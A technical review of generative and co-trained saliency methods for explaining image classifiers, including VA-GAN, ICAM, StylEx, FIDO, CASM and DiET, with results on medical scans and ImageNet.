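They also trained VA-GAN on real scans, drawn from 5,778 scans of 1,288 people. For 50 people in the test set whose impairment had progressed to Alzheimer's disease, they compared the map with the actual difference between an earlier and a later scan. The correlation was 0.27, versus 0.13 for the next best method. Even a perfect map would score well below 1, since the actual differences also include ageing and imaging noise.

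VA-GAN requires the class of each scan and produces only one map per scan. *ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) removes both limits with an autoencoder that has two encoders. The content encoder records what the classes have in common, such as the general shape and folds of the brain, and is trained to prevent a discriminator from predicting the class from its code. The attribute encoder records what distinguishes the classes, and a small layer predicts the class from its code.

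ICAM's generator combines a content code and an attribute code into a scan. To change the class of a scan, ICAM keeps its content code and replaces its attribute code with one from the other class. The map is the new scan minus the original. Users can draw many random attribute codes, discard those that the classification layer assigns to the wrong class, and calculate the mean and variance of the resulting maps. ICAM distinguished scans of people aged 45 to 60 from scans of people aged 70 to 80 with 94% accuracy. The variance in these maps was highest in the cortex and the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. This may reflect differences in how people age.

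ICAM redraws the whole scan, so it is more prone to reconstruction errors than VA-GAN. Training limits these errors by penalising the size of the map and by requiring the generator to reproduce the original scan, both directly and after changing its class and changing it back. Averaging many maps reduces random errors, but it doesn't recover details that the generator always loses.

On simulated brain lesions, the correlation was 0.435 when ICAM removed lesions and 0.332 when it added them. The same network trained with the losses of DRIT, an earlier image-translation method, scored 0.385 and 0.265, so ICAM's additional losses account for the improvement. On Alzheimer's scans, ICAM scored 0.683 and VA-GAN 0.653, a small difference given how much the scores varied between patients. VA-GAN's score is far above the 0.27 originally reported for it, probably because Bass and colleagues used different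 scans and compared the size of the changes but not their direction.

ICAM's predictions and maps both depend on the attribute code, so the maps arguably explain ICAM's own predictions, but not those of a separate classifier. *ICAM-reg* (2021) extends the method to continuous quantities, since most diseases vary in severity.

### Paired generators trained against a classifier

*Combining Similarity and Adversarial Learning to Generate Visual Explanation* (Charachon, Hudelot and colleagues, 2020) trains two generators against a given classifier. One produces an image that the classifier assigns to the opposite class, and the other produces an image that keeps its class. Both images have to stay close to the original, and the saliency map is the difference between the two generated images. The training targets come from the classifier's outputs, so the generators learn to change its decision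 even when that decision is wrong.

They used 14,863 chest X-rays, either healthy or showing pneumonia, and a ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the overlap between the top 10% of each map and the true boxes, as a share of their combined area. For the last column, they averaged the maps of ten randomly rotated, shifted, zoomed or flipped copies of each X-ray.

| Map | One pass | Average of ten copies |
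|---|---|---|
| Plain difference from the original | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| Two separate generators | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Generators sharing most layers | 0.166 | 0.218 |
| Shared layers, remaining weights kept similar | 0.220 | 0.240 |
| The same, with a second unshared layer | 0.232 | 0.272 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 0.208 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.195 | 0.244 |

Adding a second generator hardly helps by itself. The improvement comes when the two generators are similar enough to lose the same details, as in the small grid. Averaging helps every method, so the fair comparison with the masking network is 0.272 against 0.259, a narrow lead.

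Nothing in this method requires the changed image to look real, so the generators can flip the classifier's decision with small artifacts, much like an adversarial mask. In *Leveraging Conditional Generative Models in a General Explanation Framework of Classifier Decisions* (Charachon, Cournède and colleagues, 2021), discriminators compare each changed image with real images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The main version, SyCE, also has a neat way of producing the paired image. A generator g changes the class of image x, and applying g again has to restore the original. The map is

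E(x) = |g(g(x)) − g(x)|

Both images come from the same generator, so they tend to share its errors. A simpler version, CyCE, uses the difference |x − g(x)|.

Requiring realistic images reduces artifacts, but it may also make the generator change features that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier distinguishes polar bears from brown bears only by the snow. Replacing the snow with forest would be enough to change its decision. But a white bear in a forest would not look like real photographs of brown bears, so the discriminator pushes the generator to change the fur as well. The difference map would then mark the bear, although the classifier does not use it. The requirement to stay close to the original image limits such changes, and the result depends on how training weights the two requirements.

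Even without such errors, a large difference need not mean that a region is important. Charachon, Cournède and colleagues, in *Visual Explanation by Unifying Adversarial Generation and Feature Importance Attributions*, give the example of bone, which is very bright in CT scans. If the generator dims it, the difference is large even if bone has only a modest influence on the classifier. They therefore weight the difference using the classifier's gradient. With x_a for the changed image, the map is

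E(x) = (x_a − x)² · average of |∂f/∂x|

where the average covers 50 steps of a gradual blend from one image to the other. For SyCE, x is the image that kept its class.

In the small grid, the plain differences were 20 for the rib and 45 for the pneumonia, which square to 400 and 2,025. If the average gradient is 0.001 at the rib and 0.01 at the pneumonia, the weighted squares are 0.4 and 20.25. The rib's value falls from 44% of the pneumonia's to 2%.

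The next table shows the overlap with expert annotations for the top 10% of pixels on the X-rays and the top 2% on brain scans with tumours. The weighted maps are also lightly smoothed.

| Map | Pneumonia | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 paired generators | 0.232 | 0.330 |
| CyCE | 0.221 | 0.322 |
| SyCE | 0.299 | 0.411 |
| CyCE, weighted | 0.321 | 0.428 |
| SyCE, weighted | 0.335 | 0.432 |

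SyCE outperforms CyCE, which suggests that reconstruction errors considerably degrade plain difference maps. Weighting the differences by the gradient removes most of SyCE's lead, so it is a good alternative when there is no paired image.

Charachon and colleagues also tested the maps on the classifier itself, by altering pixels in order of importance and recording its response. Their score combines two versions of the test, one altering the most important pixels first and the other the least important. Weighting raised SyCE's score for pneumonia from 0.593 to 0.712, compared with 0.473 for Grad-CAM. They altered the pixels with a separately trained image-translation network, having rejected black and noise because these took the images so far from the training data that the test stopped working for every method. Using such a network may favour maps made by similar networks.

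### Shifting the code of an autoencoder

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, train an autoencoder on chest X-rays with neither labels nor a classifier. The classifier comes in only when they explain an X-ray. With z for the encoder's code of the X-ray and D for the decoder, they shift the code in the direction that most increases the classifier's output f:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

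A positive λ exaggerates the signs of the disease, and a negative λ reduces them. Cohen and colleagues choose a range of λ over which the prediction falls by 30% and rises by 5%, and decode a series of images that they can also show as an animation. The value of each pixel in the map is its largest change from D(z), the reconstruction without any shift. Changing the pixels directly along the gradient would produce an adversarial image, but the decoder makes this less likely because it has learned to draw only X-rays.

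The same autoencoder can be used with any classifier that provides gradients, so it can isolate differences between classifiers, which few trained explainers can do. For one X-ray of an enlarged heart, the map for one classifier covered both sides of the heart, while the map for another covered mostly one side. Because the image and autoencoder were the same, the difference must come from the classifiers.

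However, the autoencoder limits what the maps can show. When classifiers scored the unmodified reconstructions instead of the original X-rays, their predictions fell by 0.12 on average for images with the disease. For one classifier, the average prediction for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The maps measure changes from the reconstruction, so this loss doesn't appear as false saliency, but they can't show evidence that the autoencoder dropped.

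Large codes produced spotty changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. Smaller codes changed the size of the heart smoothly, but very small ones lost the ribs. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. The changes from large codes overlapped more with the experts' boxes even though they looked worse, which made Cohen and colleagues doubt the overlap measure.

On that measure, the maps were no better overall than simple gradients. For enlarged hearts, the overlap was 0.33 for the maps and 0.35 for gradients with one classifier, and 0.35 and 0.45 with another. For a collapsed lung, no method exceeded 0.03, although the classifiers detected the condition fairly well. One of the two radiologists in the study was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung just because a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition, was visible. If so, a map that marked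 the tube would be faithful to the classifier but still score close to zero, which may explain the low overlap.

The radiologists also judged 240 predictions, half of them false positives, with standard maps and with the new maps and animations. On a five-point scale, their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 higher with the new method. Their confidence in false positives was 0.04 higher, which was not statistically significant, so the new method did not help them catch mistakes.

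### Training a generator to keep what the classifier uses

StylEx, by Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, addresses the problem of lost evidence during training. It trains an encoder together with StyleGAN2, a generator whose internal settings often control single visible attributes, such as the size of a cat's pupils. The generator receives the image's code and the classifier's output C(x), and produces a reconstruction x′. Along with the usual losses for realism and similarity, training minimises

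KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

which measures how far the classifier's output for the reconstruction is from its output for the original. If the generator drops a detail that the classifier relies on, this loss rises.

A search then changes one setting at a time and records the effect on the classifier. It selects the setting with the largest average effect, removes the images that this setting explains, and repeats the process on the rest. This produces a short list of attributes, each shown as a pair of images. Lang and colleagues prefer this to a heatmap, which can mark a cat's eyes but cannot show whether their size or colour matters.

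They also trained the generator without the classifier and ran the same search. The table shows the share of 1,000 images for which changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision.

| Classifier | Generator trained without it | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
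| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference for faces, probably because any good face generator has to learn about glasses and wrinkles. It was essential for retinas, because a generator trained without the classifier drew every retina as healthy and so could not show the disease. A generator trained on images alone is therefore a poor basis for explaining a classifier that relies on subtle medical signs.

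These flips are good evidence that an attribute affects the classifier, because they come from running the classifier on the changed images. But the list of attributes depends on what the generator can draw. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) notes that such an explanation shows which aspects of the generator's training data matter to the classifier. If every polar bear in those data stands on snow, a single setting may control both the bear and the snow, and changing it can't show which one the classifier uses. People also have to interpret each attribute. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applies StylEx to medical images and gives this task to a panel of experts.

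### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, can replace the GAN. *Mediffusion* (2024) adds noise to a chest X-ray and then removes it while steering the result away from a disease. A separate classifier's score fell from 0.82 to 0.26 for an enlarged heart and from 0.77 to 0.16 for fluid around the lungs. Scores for other diseases changed by only 0.06 to 0.14, so the edits were fairly specific.

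Mediffusion steers the process with its own model, which both classifies and generates, so its results show that it can remove the visible signs of a disease but don't explain the separate classifier. To explain that classifier, the classifier's own gradient would have to steer the process. Reconstruction errors are also a concern, because noise erases fine detail that the model then has to fill in. Removing the noise a second time while steering toward the original class should give a suitable paired image.

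*Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by using a diffusion autoencoder, which has a code like the one Cohen and colleagues shift and a diffusion model as its decoder.

### Generators that fill in removed regions

Generators can also fill in the region hidden by a mask. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that grey, blurred or noisy fillings test the classifier on images unlike any it was trained on. They would prefer to measure its average output over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden region, which is also what an ideal surrogate outputs.

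FIDO hides parts of an image and fills them with samples from a GAN trained to fill holes in photographs. It gives each pixel a probability of being kept, draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the holes and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. The final probabilities are the saliency map. FIDO does not train an explainer, and it takes about a minute per image.

Chang and colleagues compared six fillings on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images using a ResNet classifier. The table also includes Dabkowski and Gal's explainer and the true object boxes. Lower is better for both measures.

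| Filling or method | Localisation error | Crop-based saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour with noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's explainer | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| True object boxes | 0% | 0.392 |

The GAN filling was the worst of the six at localisation and by far the best on the saliency metric, probably because its maps kept only small, informative regions, which rarely filled the true box. The maps also had the smallest share of marked pixels outside the true boxes, so the high localisation error doesn't mean they marked the wrong places. Phang and colleagues found that generative infilling did little to improve localisation for trained explainers.

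A realistic filling can put back the evidence that the mask removed, so infilling has the same drawback as a surrogate when the goal is to find shortcuts. If the classifier relies on snow and the mask keeps only the polar bear, a good infiller will usually paint snow around it. The bear will then look sufficient for the prediction, whereas a grey filling would have shown that it isn't.

Infilling doesn't always miss a shortcut. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO marked part of the net around the fish, which Dabkowski and Gal's explainer had left out. An infiller is unlikely to redraw the net once it is hidden, so hiding the net removes that evidence. Infilling is therefore most likely to miss a shortcut when it appears in nearly all images of the class, which is also when a classifier is most likely to learn it.

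Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added generative infilling to existing perturbation methods. The resulting maps were at least as accurate as the originals on localisation, deletion and the saliency metric, and they changed less when the methods' settings changed. This stability is useful because those settings are often arbitrary. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises generative fillings for constraining the result too much and replaces them with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that imitate the statistical structure of the real ones without carrying their information about the class.

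## Training the classifier together with the explainer

Most of the explainers described so far learn from a frozen classifier. The explainer can then exploit the classifier's weaknesses with adversarial masks, and the classifier has to classify masked images unlike any it was trained on. Continuing to train the classifier on masked images helps with both problems, but it also changes the classifier's weights, so the result is no longer the classifier that the user wanted to explain.

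Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, accept this change and no longer try to explain a single classifier. Their method, CASM, is designed to find every part of an image that any classifier could use. They present it mainly as a way to improve poor maps, but also suggest using it in medicine, where a doctor needs to see everything in a scan that could affect the diagnosis.

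### An image made of two identical halves

Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image consists of two copies of the same picture side by side. Two equally accurate classifiers each use only one half, one the left and the other the right. An explainer trained against either classifier marks the half that classifier uses, and its map doesn't show that the other half contains the same evidence.

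Milder versions of this extreme case are common. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's original probability. For a ResNet-50, they found nearly seven such sets per photograph, each with about seven patches. They also tested the regions that mattered to one network on other networks, and concluded that convolutional networks and transformers of similar accuracy rely on different visual features.

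Even retraining the same network can change its maps. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, changed only details such as the random seed or the order of the training images, and found that the resulting explanations were about 33% consistent on average. A score of 100% would mean that a simple classifier could not identify which network an explanation came from. The measure is strict because even a small difference, if systematic, is enough to distinguish the networks.

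### The objective over many classifiers

CASM chooses the explainer m that has the best average score over all possible classifiers f:

m = argmax E_f[S(m, f)]

The average weights each classifier in proportion to exp(−L(m, f)), where L is its classification loss on masked-out images. Classifiers that still recognise an image after the marked region is removed therefore get more weight.

Suppose the two-halves images belong to two equally common classes. When the half that a classifier uses is visible, it gives the correct class a probability of 1, so its output has an entropy of 0 bits. When that half is hidden, it gives each class a probability of 1/2, and the entropy is 1 bit. Let the score be this entropy minus half the fraction of the image that is marked.

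| Region marked | Score, classifier using the left half | Score, classifier using the right half | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left half | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| Right half | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Both halves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best mask covers only the left half of the image against the left-half classifier alone, but the whole image against both classifiers. The weights make the difference larger. When the left half is hidden, the classifier that has to guess has a loss of ln 2, so its weight is half the other's. The average is then ⅓ × 0.75 − ⅔ × 0.25 ≈ 0.08, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

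### Alternating updates

Nobody can calculate an average over all possible classifiers, so Żołna and colleagues approximate it by training the classifier and the explainer in turn. They start with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and repeat four steps:

1. The classifier takes one small training step on a batch of images and on the same images with the marked regions removed, using the true labels.
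2. The updated classifier joins a pool of earlier versions.
3. One classifier is drawn from the pool, which is the latest version half the time and a random earlier one otherwise.
4. The explainer takes one training step to improve its score against that classifier.

The procedure resembles training a GAN, with the explainer as the generator and the classifier as the discriminator. If the explainer hides a dog's head, the classifier learns to recognise the body, and the explainer then has to hide the body too. Small artifacts stop working because the classifier also learns to ignore them. Including the original images in training probably keeps the classifier from getting worse at recognising them.

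The explainer's score for each image is

S = H(f(masked-out image)) − λ · ‖m‖₁

where H is the entropy of the classifier's output. Żołna and colleagues first tried the classification loss instead, but the masks contained adversarial artifacts and could push the prediction to a similar class, such as another breed of dog. If a mask moves a husky's probability to "malamute", leaving 0.01 for "husky" and giving 0.98 to "malamute", the classification loss counts this as a success. The entropy is only about 0.18, however, out of a maximum of 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

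The explainer's loss has no smoothness term. The area penalty applies only when the classifier's predictions for the original and the masked-out image disagree, a rule that Phang and colleagues later adapted. Żołna and colleagues set λ so that the explainer marks about half of the pixels on average. The explainer receives only the image, without a class, so it can't show why a classifier scored one class higher than another.

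### How much the moving classifier helps

CASM had a localisation error of 36.1% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% for the same network trained against a fixed classifier. Ten training runs of CASM gave errors between 36.0% and 36.3%, so the difference isn't due to chance. The next table shows how the error depends on which versions of the classifier the explainer trains against. Żołna and colleagues added a version to the pool every 100 steps, up to about 30 versions.

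| Explainer | Original only | Original and latest | Latest only | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score, encoder shared with the classifier | 53.5% | 41.3% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| Classification loss, shared encoder | 75.9% | – | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| Entropy score, separate encoder | 55.5% | – | 47.2% | 46.8% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from continuing to train the classifier. Using only its latest version works nearly as well as using the pool, so the pool can be left out to save memory. Sharing the encoder also helps a great deal, because the explainer then benefits from everything the classifier learns about masked images. The choice between entropy and classification loss makes a difference of 22 points with a fixed classifier, but only about one point or less when the classifier keeps learning.

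The advantage over frozen classifiers in general is smaller than the gap between 53.5% and 36.1%, because the version with a fixed classifier has none of the usual defences against adversarial masks. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer for a frozen ResNet-50 has such defences and reached 36.7%, though it also receives the correct label.

### The inpainting test

To find out whether the masks removed evidence or only confused the classifier, Żołna and colleagues tested them on 37 other ImageNet classifiers. They removed the marked region from each image and filled the hole from nearby pixels. The simple inpainting algorithm they used has no information about objects, so it should not restore evidence that the mask had removed.

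Most of the classifiers failed on the masked-out images from the explainer trained with a fixed classifier. Inpainting these images made the classifiers much more accurate, so much of the evidence must have remained in the images. Inpainting didn't improve accuracy on CASM's masked-out images. Żołna and colleagues had tuned both explainers to mark about half of the pixels, so average mask size is unlikely to explain the difference. CASM's masks were also smoother, with a total variation of 2,500 against 7,000, although its objective doesn't reward smoothness.

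The inpainting test takes little compute and works just as well for explainers of frozen classifiers. Good results on the 37 classifiers also support the claim that CASM finds evidence many classifiers can use. But the training pool contains only versions of one ResNet-50, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a transformer may use evidence that no version of a ResNet-50 would.

### Classes that neither network has seen

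In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues trained both networks without some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They divided the classes into six groups and compared the localisation error on each. The table gives the range across groups.

| Classes used in training | Error on classes seen in training | Error on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.6–39.0% | – |
| 950 | 36.8–39.9% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 37.4–38.0% | 37.9–40.0% |
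| 500 | 38.7–39.5% | 39.5–43.1% |
| 200 | 41.3% | 45.0–48.1% |

Some groups of classes are harder than others, so the fairest comparison is between each group's error and its own error after training on all classes. Training on only 500 classes raised the error by 3.3 to 5.1 points for unseen groups and by 2.0 to 2.9 points for seen ones, so having seen a class makes only a small difference.

This is a good result for locating objects, but it also shows that the maps are far from being explanations of a classifier. A classifier has no output for a class it has never seen, so the map has no class score to explain. The explainer must have learned something general about what objects look like.

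### Varying one design choice at a time

Phang and colleagues also tested co-training when they compared design choices. Their explainer is very small, with two convolutional layers that take the ResNet-50 classifier's feature maps as input, and it doesn't receive the label. They trained each version once against a frozen classifier and once against a pool of 30 continually trained ones, then kept the best choice for the next comparison. The results in all but the last row of the table come from 50,000 images set aside from the ImageNet training set.

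| Design | Frozen classifier | Co-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | | |
| Masked-in class probability only | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Masked-out class probability only | 41.2% | 34.0% |
| Masked-out entropy only | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Masked-in and masked-out class probability | 38.0% | 33.8% |
| Masked-in class probability and masked-out entropy | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| **Classifier layers that the explainer reads** | | |
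| First block only | 48.2% | 71.9% |
| Third block only | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Fifth block only | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| Fourth and fifth blocks | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| **Replacement image** | | |
| Blur | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| Contextual Attention GAN | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| DFNet, another infilling network | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| **Discrete masks** | | |
| Contextual Attention GAN, binary mask | 42.9% | 38.1% |
| **Final design, official validation images** | 39.7% | 35.8% |

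Co-training helps most when the objective includes a masked-out term, and makes no useful difference with only the masked-in term. A likely reason is that the two networks have opposing objectives only on the masked-out image. On the masked-in image, both do better when the classifier recognises what is left. Combining the two terms clearly helps when the classifier is frozen, but with co-training it lowers the error only from 34.0% to 33.4%.

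The last two blocks contain nearly everything the explainer needs, even though their feature maps are coarse. The early blocks have finer detail but little information about what an object is. With only the first block, the co-trained explainer marked less than 1% of the image.

Like infilling, discrete masks didn't reduce the localisation error. Most masks already had values close to 0 or 1, so making them binary changed little. Infilling may matter less in co-training because the classifier is trained on masked images anyway. However, Phang and colleagues tested infilling with loss weights chosen without it, so it might do better with retuned weights.

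In Phang and colleagues' final test, co-training lowered the error by 3.9 points, far less than the 17.4 points in Żołna and colleagues' comparison. Phang and colleagues' version with a frozen classifier was a much stronger baseline because it had a smoothness penalty and both classification terms.

Part of the improvement may also come simply from marking more of each object, since co-training pushes the explainer to mark all the evidence an object provides. With the best objective, the average mask value was 0.47 with co-training and 0.36 with a frozen classifier.

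### Ten images per class

Phang and colleagues also trained the co-trained explainer on just ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, for as many steps as one pass through the full training set. Its localisation error was 38.5%, only 0.7 points higher than after one pass through all the data and 2.7 points higher than for the fully trained explainer. Results for the frozen version were similar.

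Training on 10,000 images from 1,000 classes gave better results than training on 12,500 images from 100 classes, so the variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. This suggests that someone with a trained classifier but few images should collect a few from every class.

The explainer probably needs so little data because the classifier has already learned from up to 1,250 images per class, and the explainer only has to turn the classifier's late feature maps into a mask. An explainer with its own encoder, trained from scratch, would presumably need far more images. Phang and colleagues conclude from this result that researchers should reconsider the metrics as well as the methods. If a two-layer network can do this well after seeing ten images per class, localisation error may mostly measure how well the classifier's features separate objects from their surroundings.

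### What co-training loses

Phang and colleagues write that a co-trained map "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier". For example, with the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow, the explainer first hides the snow and the classifier fails. The classifier then trains on many images labelled "polar bear" with the snow hidden, and learns to recognise the bear. The explainer now has to hide the bear as well, so the final map marks both.

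A classifier that originally relied on the bear would go through the same process in reverse and end up with much the same map, so the user could no longer tell which of the two classifiers had the shortcut. The co-trained explainer passed the same sanity checks as the frozen one, so those checks don't detect this problem.

Testing the original classifier can recover some of the lost information. In the made-up figures used earlier, it gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.80 when only the snow is visible and 0.08 when only the bear is. A user could therefore treat a co-trained map as a list of candidate regions and test each one on the original classifier with several replacement images. This takes a few extra runs per image and could miss evidence that co-training taught the classifier to ignore, such as a faint artifact that only the original responded to.

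### Keeping the changed classifier

The loss doesn't matter if the co-trained classifier is the one that people will use. Formby and colleagues train a U-Net explainer and a ResNet-18 classifier together for this purpose. Unlike in CASM, the two networks cooperate. The explainer learns to keep the parts of the image that the classifier needs, and noise with the image's mean and standard deviation replaces the rest. The classifier learns from both masked and whole images, and an extra loss term keeps its internal features for the two versions similar.

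Penalising the average mask value can dim the whole image, so training instead pushes the mask values towards a distribution with most values near 0 or 1. The target distribution averages 0.29, but the ImageNet masks averaged about 0.5, so the classification losses must have made the masks larger. On ultrasound scans, the black background satisfied most of the target by itself, and the masks often kept the whole central part of the scan.

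On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 70.22%. The co-trained one had 69.76% on whole images and 68.02% on masked ones. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, from 75.47% to 67.04% with masks. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds, the masked version had an accuracy of 59.97%, compared with 57.23% for the ordinary classifier.

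The prediction for the masked image can depend only on what the explainer passes on, which is a stronger guarantee than most saliency maps offer. However, a classifier trained with the explainer may also learn to use information encoded in the mask itself. The prediction for the whole image can depend on anything in the image, so Formby and colleagues say the masks show sufficient features and not the complete decision process. They suggest comparing the two predictions, since a disagreement means something outside the mask affected the prediction for the whole image.

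Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, go further and use a single network that outputs both a prediction and a value for each pixel. It keeps the pixels above a threshold, replaces the others and processes the image again. The training loss is

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

where L_pred compares the first prediction with the true label, L_faith compares the second prediction with the first, and L_card penalises the number of pixels kept. Because L_faith uses the network's own prediction, the kept pixels should also account for its mistakes.

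Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of pixels for a trained network is NP-complete even with a single fixed replacement image, and that approximating its size closely is also hard. This is a good argument for training the network to provide such sets, although training doesn't guarantee that they are the smallest possible. Their method can replace the remaining pixels with fixed values, random values or the most misleading values that an adversarial attack can find within set limits. The last option is the most demanding test of whether the kept pixels are sufficient.

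### Changing the classifier while preserving its behaviour

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, try to keep both the benefits of co-training and the link to the original classifier. Their method, DiET, starts with a copy g of the original classifier f. It alternates between finding the smallest mask for each image that leaves g's output nearly unchanged and training g to minimise

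‖g(x) − g(Φ(x; m))‖₁ + λ · ‖f(x) − g(x)‖₁

The first term makes g insensitive to removing everything outside the mask. The second keeps g's output for whole images close to the original classifier's. DiET optimises a separate mask for each image instead of training an explainer, but the second term could be added to a method that trains one.

The adapted classifiers made the same prediction as the originals on 99.6% of handwritten digits, 100% of chest X-rays and 99.5% of face photographs. This shows that g behaves like f on ordinary images, but not that it uses the same evidence. In the two-halves example, the left-half and right-half classifiers also agree on every image.

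The X-ray experiment is better evidence. Bhalla and colleagues added a faint patch of noise to every healthy X-ray and trained a classifier to distinguish healthy X-rays from pneumonia. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied on the patch alone. The overlap between the true patch and the map, as a share of their combined area, was 0.82 for DiET, 0.53 for the best gradient-based method and 0 for Grad-CAM. Adapting the classifier preserved its shortcut, whereas CASM's training would have pushed the classifier to use signs of pneumonia as well.

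DiET may do less well when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the original classifier uses both halves of a two-halves image. DiET looks for the smallest mask, so it could train g to use only the left half without changing g's prediction for any whole image. The map would then leave out evidence that the original classifier uses, which is the opposite of CASM's error. Bhalla and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the correct mask, but they exclude such cases by assuming that no smaller region contains all the information about the class.

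It is therefore still necessary to test the masks on the original classifier. Bhalla and colleagues did this by removing the pixels that DiET ranked lowest, and its maps generally did better than gradient-based ones. This result is more convincing than the agreement between the two classifiers' predictions, because it measures how the original responds when the supposedly unimportant parts of the image are removed.

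## What the explainer can know that the classifier does not

Freezing the classifier ensures that the explainer trains against the network it is meant to explain, but doesn't limit what else the explainer learns. The explainer can pick up outside knowledge from true labels, extra images, pretrained backbones, and patterns that recur across thousands of photographs. The extent to which this knowledge distorts the maps depends largely on how strongly the classifier's responses contradict it.

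### True labels or predicted classes

For each training image, an explainer needs a class to explain, either the image's label or the class that the classifier predicts. With the label, the explainer looks for evidence of the right class even when the classifier gets the image wrong, while with the prediction it looks for whatever led the classifier to its answer.

Suppose the classifier that relies on snow misclassifies an image of a polar bear on bare rock under a white cloud as a brown bear. The table gives made-up probabilities for two masks and the masked-in loss, −ln p, for each choice of class.

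| Mask keeps | "Polar bear" | "Brown bear" | Loss with the true label | Loss with the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| The rock | 0.03 | 0.75 | 3.51 | 0.29 |

Suppose a classifier mistakes a polar bear for a brown bear in a photo where a cloud pushes it towards "polar bear" and a rock pushes it towards "brown bear". An explainer trained on true labels would learn to mark the cloud, while one trained on the classifier's predictions would learn to mark the rock. The first map correctly shows evidence for "polar bear", but a user who wants to know why the classifier chose "brown bear" needs the second.

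*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) points out that methods that search for a convincing mask can also find one that supports a wrong label. So a mask that supports the right label doesn't show that the classifier came close to choosing it.

Stalder and colleagues train their explainer on true labels rather than the classifier's predictions, mainly because the classifier misses some objects. If a photograph shows a person and the classifier gives "person" a probability of only 0.2, the explainer still learns to mark the evidence for a person. Training on predictions would teach it to leave the "person" mask empty. Predictions would also require a cut-off, because a photograph can have several labels and the classifier scores each class separately. With a cut-off of 0.5, a class at 0.51 would count as present and one at 0.49 as absent.

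The approach assumes a classifier that performs very well on its training set, so that labels and predictions rarely conflict. Its developers would consider using predictions instead of labels if the classifier often predicted objects that weren't in the training images, but theirs did not.

If a classifier with one label per image is right about 99% of its training images, the choice between training the explainer on labels or on predictions affects only 1% of them. Either way, the explainer trains on few of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is right about only 80% of new images, a fifth of the maps that users see are for misclassified images, which made up only 1% of the training set. For investigating mistakes, it is probably better to train the explainer on predictions and to include images that the classifier did not train on.

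### Extra images and pretrained backbones

Schinagl and colleagues explain a ViT-B/16 classifier using features from a frozen DINOv3 ViT-L/16, which has more than three times as many weights as the classifier. DINOv3 learned these features independently of the classifier.

They attribute the close fit between their maps and object boundaries to training the explainer end to end, but the backbone is at least as likely a cause. Training averages the map over grid cells, so moving importance within a cell does not change the loss at that step. Shifting the grid between steps provides some information about finer detail, but probably not much. Details such as the exact outline of a polar bear's ear are therefore more likely to come from DINOv3 than from the classifier.

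A precise outline of an ear is useful if the classifier relies on the ear, but it can mislead users into thinking that the classifier itself separates the ear from the background that precisely. Training the same explainer with several backbones, while keeping the classifier and the objective unchanged, would show how much of the detail depends on the backbone.

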